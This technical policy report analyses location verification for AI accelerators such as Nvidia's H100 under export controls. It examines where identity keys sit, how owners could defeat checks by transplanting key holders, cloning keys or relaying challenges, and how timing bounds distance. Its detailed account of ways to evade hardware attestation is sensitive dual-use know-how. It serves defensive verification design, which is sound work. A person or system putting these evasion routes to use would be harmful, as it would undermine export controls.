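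The server's management controller is no better as a source of evidence, because the owner administers it. The controller is a small coprocessor with its own network connection, through which technicians can switch the machine on or off and list its parts, including its GPUs. Nvidia doesn't trust the controller with customers' data either. The company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that in confidential mode the GPU blocks the controller's access to such data and leaves it only anonymous information about the card's health.

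### What Nvidia's current GPUs do

Nvidia says it placed the H100's identity key where transplanting is self-defeating. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* states that the fuses of each H100 contain a private identity key unique to that device. These fuses are tiny elements in the silicon that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can rewrite. The white paper also describes a key fused onto the GPU, and it covers both Hopper, the H100's generation, and the newer Blackwell. The slides for *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint Nvidia and Microsoft talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), show the identity-key fuses inside the GPU. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute read Nvidia's documents the same way. He told Transformer, for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that the key needed for location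 checks is already in the processors.

In the attestation described so far, the identity key signs the answer directly. Nvidia adds a second key, and Gu and colleagues reconstruct the process as follows.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia sets the identity key in the fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second pair of keys, called the attestation key.
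3. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The attestation key signs a report containing 64 records, which hold measurements of the firmware and configuration.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked, and then checks the report.

The attestation key depends on the firmware, so a firmware update should change it. An honest customer's updated accelerator would then no longer match a registry that listed only that key. The registry's lasting entry therefore has to be the public half of the identity key.

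Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say that public key is stored in a memory chip outside the GPU, and their slides show the driver building the device certificate from it. An owner would gain nothing by moving this memory chip to a decoy. The decoy could present the right certificate, but it couldn't sign a fresh challenge.

It is less clear which part of the GPU does the signing. Besides the FSP, the H100 has a GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the device, and a security processor called SEC2. Gu and colleagues found that a public talk attributed attestation to the FSP, while Nvidia's patents attributed it to SEC2. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a company representative instead said that an isolated part of the GSP's software signs the attestation messages. The disagreement doesn't matter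 for transplanting because, according to the same thread, all three processors are on the H100 chip.

Almost all the evidence for where the key is stored comes from Nvidia. Gu and colleagues tested working H100s and captured the attestation reports and certificates, but they could observe only what entered and left the GPU. In an earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), they described their account of the parts they couldn't reach as "well-reasoned speculations". The key is probably on the die, since Nvidia's documents agree on this and the company has little reason to misstate it. A treaty partner might still reasonably want evidence that doesn't depend on Nvidia.

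### What the other security chip is for

Some Nvidia boards also carry a separate security chip that Nvidia calls an external root of trust. A root of trust is the component that all later security checks depend on. Gu and colleagues identify the one in the H100's start-up sequence as Microchip's CEC1736. This separate chip has caused some confusion about where a GPU's identity is kept.

According to the forum thread, the external chip starts first and checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's own permanent start-up code then checks the firmware again. The external chip also controls the board's flash memory and updates to it. It can attest only to itself and to what is in the flash. Nothing in the thread indicates that it holds the GPU's private identity key, so moving it from an H100 board to a decoy should leave the GPU's identity behind.

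A badly designed location check could still rely on the wrong chip. An H100 board can carry one identity fixed to the compute die and another, in the external chip, that an owner might be able to move. A regulator might well like the external chip because it attests out of band, meaning by a route that doesn't go through the server's main operating system, which the customer controls. But a landmark server that accepted the external chip's signature would locate that chip rather than the compute die. A rule that only requires "attestation" doesn't specify which identity the check should use.

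| Statement about the H100 | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The private identity key is in fuses on the GPU | Nvidia; Nertney and Mandakolathur; Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud | Documented by the manufacturer |
| A second key signs the report, and certificates link it to the identity key | Gu and colleagues captured both on working GPUs | Observed from outside the GPU |
| Only SEC2 can read the identity key | Gu and colleagues, drawing on Nvidia's patents | Inferred |
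| One particular on-die processor signs the report | The talk, the patents and the forum thread name different ones | Unresolved |
| The external chip does not hold the GPU's identity key | Nvidia's statements about the fuses and the forum's list of the chip's duties | Inferred |
| The GPU could compute without the external chip | The forum thread describes the chip as optional, and Nvidia sold Ampere boards without one | Inferred |

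The A100, a generation older than the H100, is more worrying. The United States has restricted its export to China since 2022, and Nvidia's notice shows that firmware attestation on these boards depended on the external chip. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides also show key fuses inside the Ampere GPU, but they rate its GPU attestation as only partial. It is therefore uncertain whether an A100 could give a landmark server a signature from the compute die. CSET recommends signing in firmware partly to cover chips already in the field, but for some older ones this could mean relying on a part that an owner can remove.

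Large AI systems also contain equipment with its own identity. Nvidia's *NVIDIA Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers switch trays, which connect GPUs to one another. Each tray keeps its private attestation key in a TPM. This is a sensible way to identify a tray, but if a regulator used the key to locate a whole rack, the owner could leave the tray in Singapore and move the GPUs elsewhere.

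### Proposals to use a TPM or a second processor

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the manufacturer keep the key in a TPM or something similar, but in the same report they also describe attestation as using a unique key embedded in each device. If the device is an H100 and the key is the one in its fuses, their plan resists transplanting and doesn't need a TPM. If the key is in a TPM on the server's motherboard, an owner can defeat the plan by unplugging the accelerators. They probably didn't intend the second reading, but a procurement officer or a manufacturer looking for the cheapest way to comply could adopt it. Requiring the key to be on the compute die would remove the ambiguity.

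It is hard to tell from the name "TPM" where the component is located. Microsoft's confidential virtual machines, for example, use a virtual TPM, which has no chip of its own to inspect. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe it as software inside a small protected layer beneath the customer's operating system.

A more promising idea is to have the host's TPM attest to the GPU. In Microsoft's design, software in the virtual machine can add the GPU's attestation measurements to the TPM's records, so that one signed statement covers both. The combined statement doesn't bind the two together, because the TPM only signs what the software gives it. The verifier still needs the GPU's own signature on a fresh challenge to show that a particular GPU took part. The TPM can add information about the host, but it can't replace that signature.

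Current products for attesting a processor and a GPU together have the same limit. Intel's service collects separate evidence from each and combines it, but its guide allows the GPU to be local or remote, so a valid combined result doesn't prove that the two are in the same machine. The security firm CENSUS tested H100s on Google's cloud in the spring of 2025, when Intel's combined method did not yet work there. Its paper *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes linking the two attestations by hand. The testers put a hash (a short digital summary) of the server's certificate into the CPU's signed statement, then requested the GPU's attestation from a server that presented the same certificate.

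That link let the client confirm that it was still talking to the same protected server. CENSUS also found that the H100's report covers its firmware and fuses but not the host's driver, which needs a separate check. All this is useful to a customer who wants to keep data private. But an owner who has removed the GPU can still produce the host's half of the evidence, so a location check has to require the GPU's half.

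Scher and Thiergart have a better reason to consider a separate part. Their proposal allows for a secondary processor next to existing chips, which could bring location checks to accelerators that lack a suitable identity. They estimate that one version of the FlexHEG approach could be ready in less than two years and then retrofitted to existing hardware. They also expect location attestation to need better protection against tampering. For a retrofit, this has to include protection against separation, because if the added processor only sits beside the accelerator, the owner can remove it and its attestation will still look valid.

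For GPUs that offer no attestation, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) replaces the key with a physical fingerprint of the die, so there is no component holding a key to move.

### Binding a separate key holder to its die

If the key has to be in a separate part, the designer can make that part and the compute die depend on each other. In the most direct version, the die will not work without its partner:

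1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the die and the key holder a shared secret that no other pair has.
2. When the accelerator starts, the die sends the key holder a fresh random message.
3. The key holder calculates an answer from the message and the shared secret.
4. The die checks the answer, and its compute engines stay off if the answer is wrong or late.
5. The die repeats the check while it is working.

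Each of these details blocks a way around the check. If every board of the same model used the same secret, the owner could replace the key holder with one from any other board of that model. If the message were predictable, the owner could record the answers before removing the key holder. If the die checked only at start-up, the owner could remove the key holder afterwards and run a long training job. The die also has to enforce the result in hardware, or in start-up code that the owner can't replace. Otherwise, the owner could load firmware that skips the check.

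The start-up sequence on H100 boards falls short of this. The external chip checks the GPU's firmware, but the public accounts don't describe the GPU requiring a response from one particular external chip. Nvidia's Ampere notice suggests that the GPU doesn't require one, at least on boards built without the chip.

The fourth step refers to a late answer because binding fails if the partner can answer from a distance. Suppose the key holder is in Singapore and the die is in Shenzhen. The landmark server challenges the key holder and gets a prompt reply. The die also challenges its partner, the key holder, and the owner forwards the challenge to Singapore and the answer back to Shenzhen. If the die accepts the answer, the accelerator runs and the landmark server detects nothing wrong. This is relaying in reverse, since the owner forwards the die's challenges to the key holder instead of the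 server's challenges to the accelerator. A stricter time limit on the landmark server's challenge won't help, because that exchange takes place entirely within Singapore.

The accelerator's clock is therefore the one that matters. A signal crosses a circuit board in about a nanosecond, while the round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds in ordinary fibre. Small security chips can take tens of milliseconds to compute a signature, which would hide the extra delay, so the timed part of the exchange should use a much simpler calculation. If the die allowed only a tenth of a millisecond for the whole reply, its partner could be no more than about 10 kilometres away by fibre. The die also needs a clock that the owner can't slow down.

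Binding can also work in the other direction, so that the key holder signs for the landmark server only after its own compute die has responded. After a transplant, each location check would then require a round trip to Shenzhen, and the server would measure the added delay. The key holder could also set a short deadline for the die's response. This version stops the accelerator from passing the check but not from computing, which makes it easier to reconcile with Nvidia's promise of no kill switches.

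Both versions require the compute die to keep a secret. In a new chip, a die that can protect a secret well enough for binding can usually hold the identity key itself, so the separate part is unnecessary. A separate key holder makes more sense when it offers something the die can't, such as a tamper-responding enclosure. For accelerators already in use, Nvidia might be able to add a form of binding through signed firmware, but only if the die has a suitable secret and the owner can't keep using the old firmware.

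Without a secret in the die, the designer must bind the two parts physically, by enclosing them so that separating them destroys the key or disables the accelerator. This avoids redesigning the die, but any such enclosure makes cooling and repair harder.

Pairing parts can also cause problems for honest owners. Apple pairs the fingerprint sensor in some iPhones with the phone's processor, and in 2016 a software update disabled some phones after independent repairers had replaced the sensor. Apple apologised and released an update that restored the phones. Similarly, a roughly $30,000 accelerator could stop working, or stop passing its checks, because a security chip worth a few dollars had failed. The manufacturer would need a trusted way to pair a replacement, which would give smugglers a reason to pose as customers who need a repair.

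### What would settle the question

Nvidia could resolve much of the uncertainty by briefly stating, for each product, which component signs location challenges, where that component's private key is stored, and what the compute die does if the component is missing. The public documents cover the first two points fairly well for the H100's confidential-computing attestation, apart from the dispute over which processor signs, but they don't show that a future location feature will use the same key. If regulators write rules before they have this information, they should require the signature to come from a key on the compute die or from a key holder bound to that die.

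Nvidia's H100 has already had some outside checking. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the H100 has passed validation at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for equipment that protects sensitive data, and points to a public security policy. Such policies normally define the boundary of the module under test and list the keys inside it, so this one is an obvious place to check Nvidia's account. But the standard is about protecting keys and cryptographic functions, so a separate security chip could pass the same kind of validation and still be easy to transplant.

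An independent teardown would give better evidence. A laboratory could buy several boards of each model and test whether the identity stays with the compute die when other parts change, and whether the accelerator still computes without the external chip. Six H100s would cost less than $200,000 at 2025 prices, which is small next to the yearly cost of a landmark network. The laboratory should publish which parts it tested and which identity the verifier received, because finding that attestation still works is useless if the wrong chip supplied the signature.

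The laboratory would also have to repeat the work for each generation. From the driver's code, Gu and colleagues concluded that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell GPUs, which the FSP did on Hopper. They think Nvidia is gradually moving early security functions into SEC2. So far the functions seem to have moved only within the die, which would not help an owner trying to transplant the key. A later design could put them in a separate chip and still answer a landmark server in the same way.

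## Cloning, and what it costs to copy a key

Putting the identity key on the compute die stops an owner from moving the key without the die, but not from copying it. With a copy of the key, the decoy in Singapore can be a cheap computer with no GPU, because a laptop can sign a message in about a millisecond.

Cloning weakens an argument that GeoComply, a location-analytics company, and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, make in a February 2026 paper supporting the Chip Security Act. They say a smuggler can make a chip appear farther from a landmark server than it is, but never closer. Physics guarantees this only for the device that sends the reply, which after cloning is a laptop rather than the chip. The argument therefore also depends on nobody being able to copy the key.

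Binding the key holder to its compute die doesn't prevent cloning either. The key holder's circuits may allow it to sign only after its own die has responded, but a laptop with the same key can sign without that check. Even if the die won't run without its key holder, the owner can still use it, because both are together in Shenzhen.

An owner can clone a key wherever the manufacturer put it, and the key's location changes only the cost. That cost includes any hardware the owner might break while reading the key. If the key is in a separate security chip worth a few dollars, and the compute die runs without that chip, the owner can ruin the chip and still have a working accelerator. If the key is on the compute die, the same mistake costs about $30,000.

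### "Unextractable" and Nvidia's own threat model

GeoComply and the American Security Fund describe the key as "unique, unextractable". Nvidia's documents support the claim that it is unique, and *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) adds that Nvidia destroys every other copy of the key during manufacturing.

Nvidia doesn't promise the second. In the 2025 edition of that white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur say the threats Confidential Computing covers include software attacks, attempts to return to older firmware, and "basic physical attacks", such as fitting a device that eavesdrops on the connection between the GPU and the server. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. One attack Nvidia leaves out, according to Gu and colleagues, is opening the GPU's package to tap the links between the processor and its memory. They report that Nvidia considers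 this highly impractical in its threat model, so the GPU doesn't encrypt that memory while it is in use.

An attack that is out of scope may still fail, but an owner has more time to attack the identity key than a thief has to attack the keys that protect a customer's data. The GPU destroys those data keys when it resets, so the thief has to extract them while the machine is running. The identity key is stored in fuses and never changes, so an owner can take the accelerator offline for a month and work on it in a laboratory.

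Other manufacturers set similar limits on the attacks they defend against. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* (2025) describes Daniel Genkin's research on weaknesses in the protected modes that cloud services, finance and defence contractors rely on, including those of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. In response to the work by Genkin and his co-authors, Intel (2025) said that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope.

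Researchers have extracted protected information from microcontrollers and other small processors. Tee and Happel cite this work when they warn that GPU keys could be vulnerable too, but they don't cite an extraction from a data-centre GPU. An H100 is far more complex than a microcontroller, which probably makes extraction more expensive, but it is hard to say by how much.

Policy researchers have mostly left the question open. Brass and Aarne say their scheme assumes the chip can keep its key secret, and they leave the cryptographic side to future research. Scher and Thiergart discuss using the same protected mode to test AI models under a treaty, and think existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. It would be more accurate to say that an H100's key is hard to extract and that the cost of extracting it is unknown.

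### When cloning pays

Whether an owner would bother depends on four quantities:

- *c*, the cost of extracting the key from one accelerator;
- *p*, the share of accelerators that the attempt destroys;
- *V*, the value of one accelerator;
- *G*, the extra amount the owner gains when an accelerator works in Shenzhen instead of Singapore.

Cloning pays only when

*c* + *pV* < *G*.

This slightly overstates the owner's gain, because an accelerator destroyed in the attempt brings none. The exact condition is *c* + *pV* < (1 − *p*)*G*. The decoy adds almost nothing to the cost, since one cheap computer can hold thousands of keys.

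The table below sets *V* at $30,000, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025. All the other figures, including a *G* of $15,000, are invented for illustration.

| Type of extraction | *c* | *p* | Expected cost, *c* + *pV* | Expected gain, (1 − *p*)*G* | Profit or loss per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, few losses | $2,000 | 5% | $3,500 | $14,250 | +$10,750 |
| Cheap, many losses | $2,000 | 40% | $14,000 | $9,000 | −$5,000 |
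| Expensive, few losses | $20,000 | 5% | $21,500 | $14,250 | −$7,250 |
| Always destructive | $2,000 | 100% | $32,000 | $0 | −$32,000 |

With these numbers, cloning at $2,000 an attempt stops paying off once about 29% of the accelerators are lost. Even if extraction were free, cloning would stop paying off once a third were lost.

In the last row, the attack destroys the accelerator. The owner is left with a decoy that answers perfectly in its place, so the registry is wrong, but no smuggler has gained any computing power. A report that a laboratory has read the key out of a GPU would therefore mean little for smuggling unless the GPU still worked afterwards and kept working. An accelerator that fails after two weeks of training is nearly as bad for the owner as one that never starts.

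A state might accept much worse odds. If it can't buy advanced accelerators legally, it might value each one in Shenzhen at $100,000 more than the same accelerator in Singapore. It could then pay $20,000 per attempt, lose up to about 60% of the accelerators, and still gain overall. The losses would hurt, though, because such a state is short of accelerators. For any covert adversary, *G* should also be reduced by the expected cost of getting caught, which for a reseller might include losing next year's supply.

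### One key at a time, or all of them at once

The formula assumes that the owner has to repeat the extraction for every accelerator. If each accelerator has its own key, the total cost for *N* accelerators is *F* + *N*(*c* + *pV*), where *F* is the one-off cost of learning how to extract a key.

If *F* is $5 million and the other values are those in the first row of the table, the owner would need about 465 accelerators to recover the investment. A reseller with 200 would lose money, while one with 5,000 would make about $49 million. So even with unique keys, the protection of each accelerator is not entirely independent, because the knowledge gained on the first one carries over to the rest. But the work must still be repeated for each accelerator. At $2,000 each, cloning the more than 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites would cost over $900 million before counting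 any losses. If one set of laboratory equipment handled one accelerator a day, 5,000 would take almost 14 years.

If many accelerators share a secret, the owner has to pay for only one successful extraction, and it doesn't matter if the attempts destroy chips. Ruining 100 accelerators to free 5,000 would be worthwhile. The same is true if the factory calculates each key from a master secret and the chip's serial number, because anyone with the master secret could work out every key, even though the keys all look different.

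| What leaks | What an attacker can do with it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator's identity key | Impersonate that accelerator permanently | The next accelerator has a different key |
| One accelerator's attestation key | Impersonate it until its firmware changes | Verifiers can insist on updated firmware |
| A master secret | Impersonate every accelerator whose key came from it | Only new hardware |
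| Copies of keys left at the factory | Impersonate every accelerator in the file | Destroying the copies promptly |
| The key with which Nvidia signs certificates | Create certificates for false identities | A registry that lists each accelerator's own public key |
| A firmware flaw that reveals keys | Impersonate any accelerator that runs the flawed version | A patch, for keys that nobody has copied yet |

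Nertney's account of the H100 is somewhat reassuring about the third and fourth rows. But if Nvidia had to destroy copies of the private keys, copies existed, at least briefly, and the security of every H100 depends partly on what happened in the factory. American regulators will probably take Nvidia's word for this, but a rival state that has signed a treaty would want to know how Nvidia generated the keys and who could see them.

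The row on certificates affects what a regulator should record in the registry. All H100 certificates lead back to the same Nvidia authority. Someone who stole that authority's signing key could forge a certificate for a given device, and a landmark server that accepts any certificate from the authority for that device would accept it. A server that compares the accelerator's public key with one recorded before the sale would reject the forgery, because the forged identity would have a different public key. Storing 5,000 public keys takes very little space, so there is little reason to leave this check out.

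Firmware flaws are harder to plan for. Nertney explains that Nvidia has encrypted its firmware since the T4, an earlier data-centre GPU, so that attackers can't easily search it for weaknesses. The encryption also makes it harder for independent researchers to find them first. A patch would come too late for any accelerator whose identity key had already leaked, since nobody can rewrite the fuses.

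The H100's identity key uses an elliptic-curve signature scheme, so a large enough quantum computer could also calculate the private key from the public one. An attacker with such a computer would need only the public keys in the registry, and *c* would fall to almost nothing for every accelerator listed there.

### Looking for two devices with one identity

Cloning leaves two devices that can sign with the same key, which seems easy to detect. Landmark servers could raise an alarm whenever one identity responded from Singapore and then, ten minutes later, from near Shenzhen. Banks similarly flag a card used in two countries on the same afternoon.

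The owner avoids the alarm by letting only the decoy contact the landmark servers. The original accelerator can train models in Shenzhen without ever contacting them. Changing the key after every check wouldn't help, even on hardware that allowed it, because the decoy could make each change on its own.

Nvidia might also detect the original through its remote attestation service. A customer in Shenzhen who wants proof that genuine hardware is protecting its data may ask the accelerator to attest, and the evidence may go to that service. According to Nertney, the service stores each challenge for 24 hours with a digest of the device's public key, and the same server rejects the challenge if it receives it again for that device. This guards against replayed answers, but a clone and its original would each sign fresh challenges, so both would pass. To catch them, Nvidia would have to keep a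 longer record of where each identity appears and compare it with the registry. The customer could also avoid the service, because Nvidia planned a local form of verification for sites without an internet connection.

Duplicate detection is more likely to work when an accelerator is resold. A later buyer in Malaysia may not know about the decoy in Singapore. If that buyer registers the accelerator in good faith, two devices will be using the same identity. But if the first seller and the Malaysian buyer used separate verification systems that never pooled their records, each system would have a record of only one device, and the duplicate would go unnoticed. This is an argument for CSET's recommendation to put a single body in charge.

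### Revoking a copied key

Nvidia can revoke a copied key by adding its certificate to a public list, but only after somebody discovers the copy. Phone networks can block stolen handsets because the victims report them. A cloned accelerator has no such victim, and the person who knows about the copy is the owner who made it.

Detection therefore has to come from outside, perhaps from an employee who talks or customs officers who seize a server on its way to Shenzhen. If the officers can get an accelerator in that server to sign a message, they can look up its identity in the registry. A record that the same identity answered from Singapore that morning would be strong evidence of fraud.

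Revocation at that point would stop the decoy from passing further checks, but accelerators already in Shenzhen would keep working, because they don't need a valid certificate to compute. Investigators might prefer to leave the keys valid for a while and watch who maintains the decoy. Revocation would also harm a later buyer who had no part in the fraud, because the accelerator can't receive a new fused key and would have no way to prove its identity.

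After a shared breach, Nvidia would have to revoke every accelerator that might be affected, because genuine and copied keys produce identical signatures. The regulator would then lose track of all the legitimate ones at once. Verifiers would also have to check the current revocation list, and Nertney warns that local verification may rely on outdated data.

### Measuring the price of extraction

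Most of this disagreement is about how much it costs per chip to extract the identity key from a current accelerator without breaking the accelerator. An independent laboratory could measure this. It should report *c*, *p* and the one-off cost *F* separately, since a reseller and a state would weigh them differently. It could publish these numbers without publishing the method.

Ten H100s could be enough for the test, at a hardware cost of about $300,000. If all ten ran a normal training load for several weeks afterwards, the laboratory could conclude with 95% confidence that the method destroys fewer than 26% of accelerators, just below the 29% at which cloning stopped paying in the $2,000 example. If the method destroyed all ten, the true share of accelerators destroyed would very probably be above 74%, and few resellers would want to try it. That result would be weaker evidence than a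 success, however, because another laboratory might have more skill or find a gentler method. The test would also need repeating as laboratory equipment improves.

If copying a key cost $2,000 and few accelerators were lost in the process, the case for hardware fingerprints would be strong. At $50,000 per copy, the stored key would be secure enough against most resellers, though a state might still pay.

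## Relaying, and what timing can rule out

Relaying leaves the accelerator intact in Shenzhen, with its identity key still inside. Neither putting the key on the compute die nor protecting it better against extraction stops relaying, because the owner only wants the chip's signatures.

Even in an honest data centre, the server's main processor passes challenges to the GPU and returns the signatures. In an implementation note that builds on Brass and Aarne's paper, IAPS accepts this arrangement as long as the processor can only pass on what the GPU has signed. A relay does the same job over 2,600 kilometres instead of a few centimetres. The messages are the same in both cases, so the landmark server has to rely on their timing to tell the two apart.

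### Distance bounding

Cryptographers studied this problem decades before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) gives the example of a person who identifies herself cryptographically at the entrance to a building. The lock has to verify that she is at the door, since an impostor there could otherwise relay messages between the lock and her while she is somewhere else. The paper's solution, first presented in 1993, is to time a series of very short exchanges. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on her distance.

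Jangid, Engelmann and Lin (2026), in *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols*, describe a later version by Hancke and Kuhn, in which the two sides share a secret key. Jangid and colleagues wanted to stop strangers from working out whose Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices belong together, but the exchange itself is general:

1. The verifier and the device send each other fresh random numbers.
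2. Each side combines those numbers with the shared key to calculate the same two rows of bits.
3. The verifier starts a clock and sends one random bit.
4. The device immediately returns the next bit from the first row if it received a zero, or from the second row if it received a one.
5. They repeat this for many rounds, and the verifier accepts only if every answer is right and on time.

The slow calculation is over before the clock starts. Looking up a single bit takes almost no time, so the verifier can set a time limit too short for a decoy to consult a distant device. The decoy could question the device in advance, but it would get only one of the two possible answers for each round. It would answer correctly about three times in four, so its chance of passing all 64 rounds would be about one in 100 million.

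A check on an accelerator can be cruder than this. A full signature is enough over 2,600 kilometres, as long as the chip's signing time doesn't vary by more than a few milliseconds.

Brands and Chaum's protocols stop an outsider who relays between a verifier and an honest device. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) points out that they do not stop what cryptographers call terrorist fraud, in which the distant key holder deliberately helps an accomplice near the verifier. A common defence is to design the answers so that anyone able to give all of them on time would also know the secret key. This works only if the key holder is unwilling to give the key away.

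A person might well refuse to share a key that also opens her bank account, but a chip owner who has extracted an identity key has no such reason to keep it to himself. A decoy with a copy of the key passes any distance-bounding protocol, because timing can only limit the distance to the nearest copy. Relaying gives an owner less power than copying the key, because even the owner can't get the chip's answers ahead of time.

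### The cuckoo attack

In the cuckoo attack, malicious software passes a user's questions to a genuine TPM in another computer. As Parno explained in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, this works because a TPM's certificate shows that its key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in.

A chip registry partly closes this gap by tying each accelerator to one public key. But if the correct chip is somewhere it isn't supposed to be, the owner can still forward the challenge to it.

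Parno considered cutting the suspect computer off from the network so that the malicious software couldn't reach the distant TPM. He rejected the idea because an attacker with a TPM in hand could extract its key and load it into the software beforehand. In this report's terms, the attacker would switch from relaying to cloning. Parno's more promising remedies, such as a special port or a printed code on the case, require someone to be at the machine. Even an inspector at the rack has to make sure the machine isn't forwarding her questions.

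He also considered distance bounding, but TPMs took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied considerably. Light could circle the Earth almost four times in half a second. More recently, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites a similar time, about 550 milliseconds, for a signed statement from a physical TPM.

A long signing time would be harmless if it were constant, because the server could subtract it. But a detour to Shenzhen adds only 26 milliseconds in fibre, about 5% of the 550-millisecond signing time. If a TPM's signing time varies by more than 26 milliseconds, a single reply can't show whether the signature came from Singapore or Shenzhen. So a regulator who put the identity key in the server's TPM would make transplanting easy and relaying harder to detect.

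### From milliseconds to kilometres

In Brass and Aarne's formula, a device whose message takes *t* milliseconds to travel one way through fibre is at most 200 × *t* kilometres away. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the limit becomes 300 × *t*. The server measures the whole round trip, including the time the chip spends signing, so the full formula is

*D* = *v* × (*R* − *P*) / 2,

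where *D* is the maximum distance, *v* the speed of the signal, *R* the measured round trip and *P* the shortest time in which the chip could have produced its signature. Each millisecond of travel time in the round trip allows for 100 kilometres of fibre, or 150 kilometres of vacuum.

If the declared data centre is 20 kilometres from the landmark server, the challenge and reply make a round trip of 40 kilometres, which takes at least 0.2 milliseconds in fibre. Shenzhen is 2,600 kilometres away, so the round trip is 5,200 kilometres and takes at least 26 milliseconds in fibre, or about 17 in a vacuum.

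The decoy can't improve on this by being close to the server. It receives the challenge after 0.1 milliseconds, but it has no identity key and could not have predicted the challenge, so it has to forward it to Shenzhen and wait for a reply. A faster computer in the decoy wouldn't shorten the wait, and moving the decoy can't make the route shorter than a straight line between the server and the real accelerator.

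All this assumes that the server times a signed reply. If it times an ordinary ping, which needs no signature, the decoy can answer by itself in a fraction of a millisecond. The procedure that IAPS outlines could have a similar weakness. In it, the chip first proves its identity, and landmark servers then send a series of timing messages. If the identity key signs only at the start of the session, the decoy could fetch that one signature from Shenzhen, then answer every timing message locally. Each timed reply therefore needs a fresh signature, and the server must keep timing until the whole signature arrives.

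The time limit should depend on the nearest forbidden place, since a regulator doesn't know in advance that the accelerator went to Shenzhen. The nearest large part of China to Singapore is Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometres away. No signal can make that round trip in less than about 13 milliseconds, so a server in Singapore could reject every reply that took longer. A genuine chip 20 kilometres away would still have almost 13 milliseconds for routers, software and signing. Avellar and Grunewald rate timed checks as highly effective, and the physics supports that rating at this range.

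### Why honest chips fail

The margin is much smaller when the landmark server is far from the chip. Using the speed of light in a vacuum is the safest choice, because no equipment can beat it, but real networks are much slower. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne concluded that genuine chips fairly close to a landmark server might often fail such a limit, perhaps in more than half of cases.

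Much of the problem is that Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 kilometres apart. It travelled 11,050 kilometres, passing through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. By the formula, a chip that took 356 milliseconds to answer a server in Seoul could be anywhere on Earth.

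Brass and Aarne's example from Japan shows how much the result depends on the assumed speed. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark server in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, so at the speed of light in fibre it is at most 933 kilometres from the server. They conclude that it can't plausibly be in China, and they rule out North Korea only because its connections are so poor. A chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds and could be up to 4,848 kilometres away, so it needs investigating. But at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to about 1,400 kilometres, which includes Shanghai. The Tokyo chip then fails the check too, even though it really is in Japan, unless the regulator puts a landmark server in Tokyo.

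Repeating the measurement helps with some of these failures. IAPS suggests using the fastest of about 20 replies, and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern lasts for hours or days. Congestion can only add delay, so the fastest reply is the least distorted. This helps honest owners without helping dishonest ones, because even the fastest relayed reply includes the trip to Shenzhen. Repetition doesn't help a chip whose traffic always takes a roundabout route. That chip needs a closer landmark server or a better connection to an existing one.

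### What a millisecond of slack costs

A regulator who gets too many false alarms will be tempted to raise the time limit. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate what this gives away. If *T* is the longest reply time the server accepts and *T*ₘᵢₙ is the fastest reply from an honest chip, an owner can hide a fibre relay of up to

*d* = 200 × (*T* − *T*ₘᵢₙ) / 2 kilometres.

Every extra millisecond therefore hides about 100 kilometres.

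They apply this to a proposed GPU with a 5G radio inside its package. A licensed carrier, not the chip's owner, would run a small mobile network at the data centre, so the challenge would never pass through the owner's server. In their simulations of ordinary 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the time limit was about 39 milliseconds. By the formula, that gap could hide a relay of 3,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. With a low-latency form of 5G, the gap shrank to 2.6 milliseconds, which could hide a relay of 260 kilometres.

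The formula is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that every relayed reply, apart from its detour, is delayed as little as the fastest honest one. When Rajaraman and colleagues simulated the relays, the server rejected every reply from 2,000 kilometres or more on ordinary 5G, and from 300 kilometres or more on the fast version. At 1,000 kilometres on ordinary 5G, it rejected only 0.4% of replies. A chip on ordinary 5G often has to wait its turn to transmit, and the detour's extra travel time could fit within that wait. These results come from simulating a single chip on an otherwise empty network, so a real installation might do better or worse.

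In these simulations, 99.9% of honest replies met the time limit. At that rate, a regulator that checked 5,000 honest accelerators once an hour would get about 120 false alarms a day. An automatic penalty would be worse. Rajaraman and colleagues calculated that if each chip permanently erased its key after one late reply, 11 of 20 honest chips on the fast network would lose their keys within 1,000 checks.

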